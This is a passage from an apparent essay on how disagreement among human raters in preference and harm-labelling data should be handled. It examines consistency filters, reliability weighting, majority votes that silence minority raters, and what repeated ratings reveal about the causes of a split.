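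The measure of inconsistency can penalise raters for recognising that prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. It divides the variance of a rater's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. Suppose three prompts in a theme deserve scores of 20, 60 and 100. A rater who gives exactly those scores looks inconsistent, while one who gives 95, 100 and 100 looks consistent, if both use similar scores elsewhere. The second rater also has a much higher average. This could explain why consistent raters in PluriHarms judged prompts more harmful, a finding that Ghafouri and colleagues present as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness.

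Filtering therefore changes the labels, but nothing shows that it makes them more accurate. One test would be to have experts assess how much harm an answer to each flipped prompt could do, then check which set of labels better matches their assessments. Another would be to train a reward model on each set and compare the two. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve reward models.

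### Weighting raters by their own consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score:

L = Σⱼ Reliabilityⱼ × Lⱼ

Lⱼ is the total loss on rater j's labels. The reliability score combines up to four checks. Three test whether the rater gives the same response at a later time, when the wording changes, and when the order changes. The fourth tests whether the rater's responses to related items are consistent with each other. On a 100-point scale, two ratings within 15 points of each other would count as the same response.

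Like the monitoring that Liu and colleagues propose, this self-consistency score doesn't depend on other raters' judgments. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer the longer answer and three always prefer the shorter one. Each of the seven agrees with 67% of the other raters, and each of the three with only 22%, so weighting by agreement would give each majority rater three times as much influence as each minority rater. All ten are perfectly consistent with themselves, so weighting by self-consistency would give them equal influence.

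Raters can disagree with one another even when each scores consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Random scores would be that close 52% of the time. Yet agreement between raters was low, with an ordinal alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Discarding contested pairs from such data would mostly remove stable judgements.

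Like any check based on repetition, the method gives full weight to someone who consistently misreads the question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria and testing whether groups that agree on most items disagree on particular ones.

A consistency filter can also penalise careful raters. Someone who sees two equally good answers may choose A one week and B the next, and the switch accurately reflects their indifference. Raters' consistency scores are therefore comparable only if the raters repeat the same pairs, or pairs that are equally close. Filtering for consistency can also remove close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that "slightly better" preferences were less repeatable than "much better" ones, then tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs.

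Repeating 5% of items costs little, adding $250 to a $5,000 project in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater the minimum, but that is too few to weight raters precisely. A rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeated items.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking a rater's consistency without repeating any comparisons, by testing whether their choices are transitive, as they should be if the rater applies the same criterion throughout. The test requires comparisons among at least three answers and is easy to pass by luck. Someone who flips a coin for all three comparisons will give a consistent order 75% of the time, compared with a 50% chance of giving the same choice when one comparison is repeated.

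### Whose judgements disappear

Agreement weighting reduces some groups' influence more than others'. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to a group that a hateful message targets. A panel of five will contain a majority from that group less than 1% of the time, so the group's members can almost never decide the label by themselves. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), an analysis of hate-speech labels, cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong in such cases.

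In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement in training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. They then trained seven language models with DPO on toxicity ratings processed in different ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

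| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The quantity of data explains part of the result, because using every rating gives about three times as many labels as using one per answer. The full-agreement set must have been small, since raters differed on about 85% of answers. But quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging gives only one label per answer and did nearly as well as using every rating. The majority-vote set may have been smaller than the averaged one, because three raters choosing among five categories often don't reach a majority. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the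 models served minorities better.

The same study found that groups gave different ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher emotional awareness rating. But raters within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared also disagreed with each other, with an alpha for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44. Giving every group equal weight would therefore still hide much of the disagreement.

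*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tries to recover the disagreement that a majority vote hides by learning a set of rules from each group's safety ratings. The rules learned from majority groups, such as white people and women in that dataset, mostly matched those from the majority vote. Minority groups' rules revealed more of the disagreements, and the paper proposes adding these rules to the majority's. But the rules can only make content count as less safe, so they can't represent a minority that considers something harmless when most people object.

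Predicting each rater separately does not fully solve the problem either. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports that personalised models predicted harm ratings better than models of the consensus, though all its raters lived in the United States. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that individual predictions were more accurate for people who agreed with others, and that having more labels from a person did not significantly improve accuracy. A developer may therefore still model people with unusual views badly, even after collecting extra ratings from them.

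Most people can also be in the minority on at least one feature. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that one person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 30% of people hold the less common preference on each of these three features independently, 66% are in the minority on at least one and 2.7% on all three.

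### When the majority should decide

Agreement weighting is justified when a question has a right answer. If each rater independently recognises the correct answer 60% of the time, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time. The same increase misrepresented people's tastes in the first table, but here it corrects their mistakes. Agreement weighting helps only if raters are right more often than wrong. If 60% of them miss a subtle error, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time, and agreement weights would reinforce the mistake.

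Some disagreement is also accidental, as when raters miss a factual error or a broken output, and nobody benefits from a model that preserves those votes.

Even when tastes differ, a model that knows nothing about the user has to choose an answer. If 60% of users prefer A, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52%. Reinforcement learning tends towards always giving A. With a reward difference of 0.41 and a drift penalty β of 0.1, a model that initially gives both answers equally often will end up giving A 98% of the time.

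This is a reason to follow the majority when answering, but not to discard the split earlier. Accurate reward differences still matter when training improves answers to one prompt at the expense of another, because a gain on a 60–40 question should not outweigh a loss on a 95–5 one. Knowing that people are divided can also reveal a better third answer, such as asking what the user wants or giving a short reply and offering more detail. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can miss this if they select one target when several answers are acceptable.

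### Data that would tell the cases apart

A single round of anonymous votes can't show why people disagree. Suppose 100 raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40. Each rater may have a fixed taste, in which case all of them would make the same choice if they saw the pair again. Or every rater may waver, choosing A with a probability of 60%, in which case only about 52% would repeat their choice. About 500 repeated ratings spread across a dataset would estimate the overall repeat rate to within four or five percentage points, far more precisely than 20 repeats would estimate one person's rate.

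| Cause of the split | When the same rater judges the pair again | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Choice often changes | The rater also fails on pairs with an obvious winner |
| Nearly equal answers | Choice often changes, even for careful raters | Most raters choose a tie or a slight preference |
| No settled preference | Choice often changes | Rewording the question changes it too |
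| Different readings of the criterion | Choice stays the same | Raters give different reasons, and clearer instructions reduce the split |
| Different tastes | Choice stays the same | The same people dissent on similar pairs |
| A missed factual error | Choice may stay the same | Raters change their minds when they see the error |

To check whether the same people dissent on similar pairs, a developer needs a stable, anonymous identifier for each rater. Reading behaviour could also help explain dissent. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading text was associated with higher agreement between raters, while going back and forth between the two answers was associated with lower agreement. Going back and forth suggests the rater found the choice hard, so a developer should not treat every dissenting vote as careless.

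*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each rater's labels, along with information about the raters' backgrounds. Others could then reweight the votes to match a population that the original raters did not represent. The paper compares this with courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote but also publish the dissenting opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practices, describes methods that estimate a distribution of labels for each item, including a version of Dawid and Skene's method. These distributions preserve uncertainty about an item's label, but showing that the same people keep dissenting requires their individual votes.
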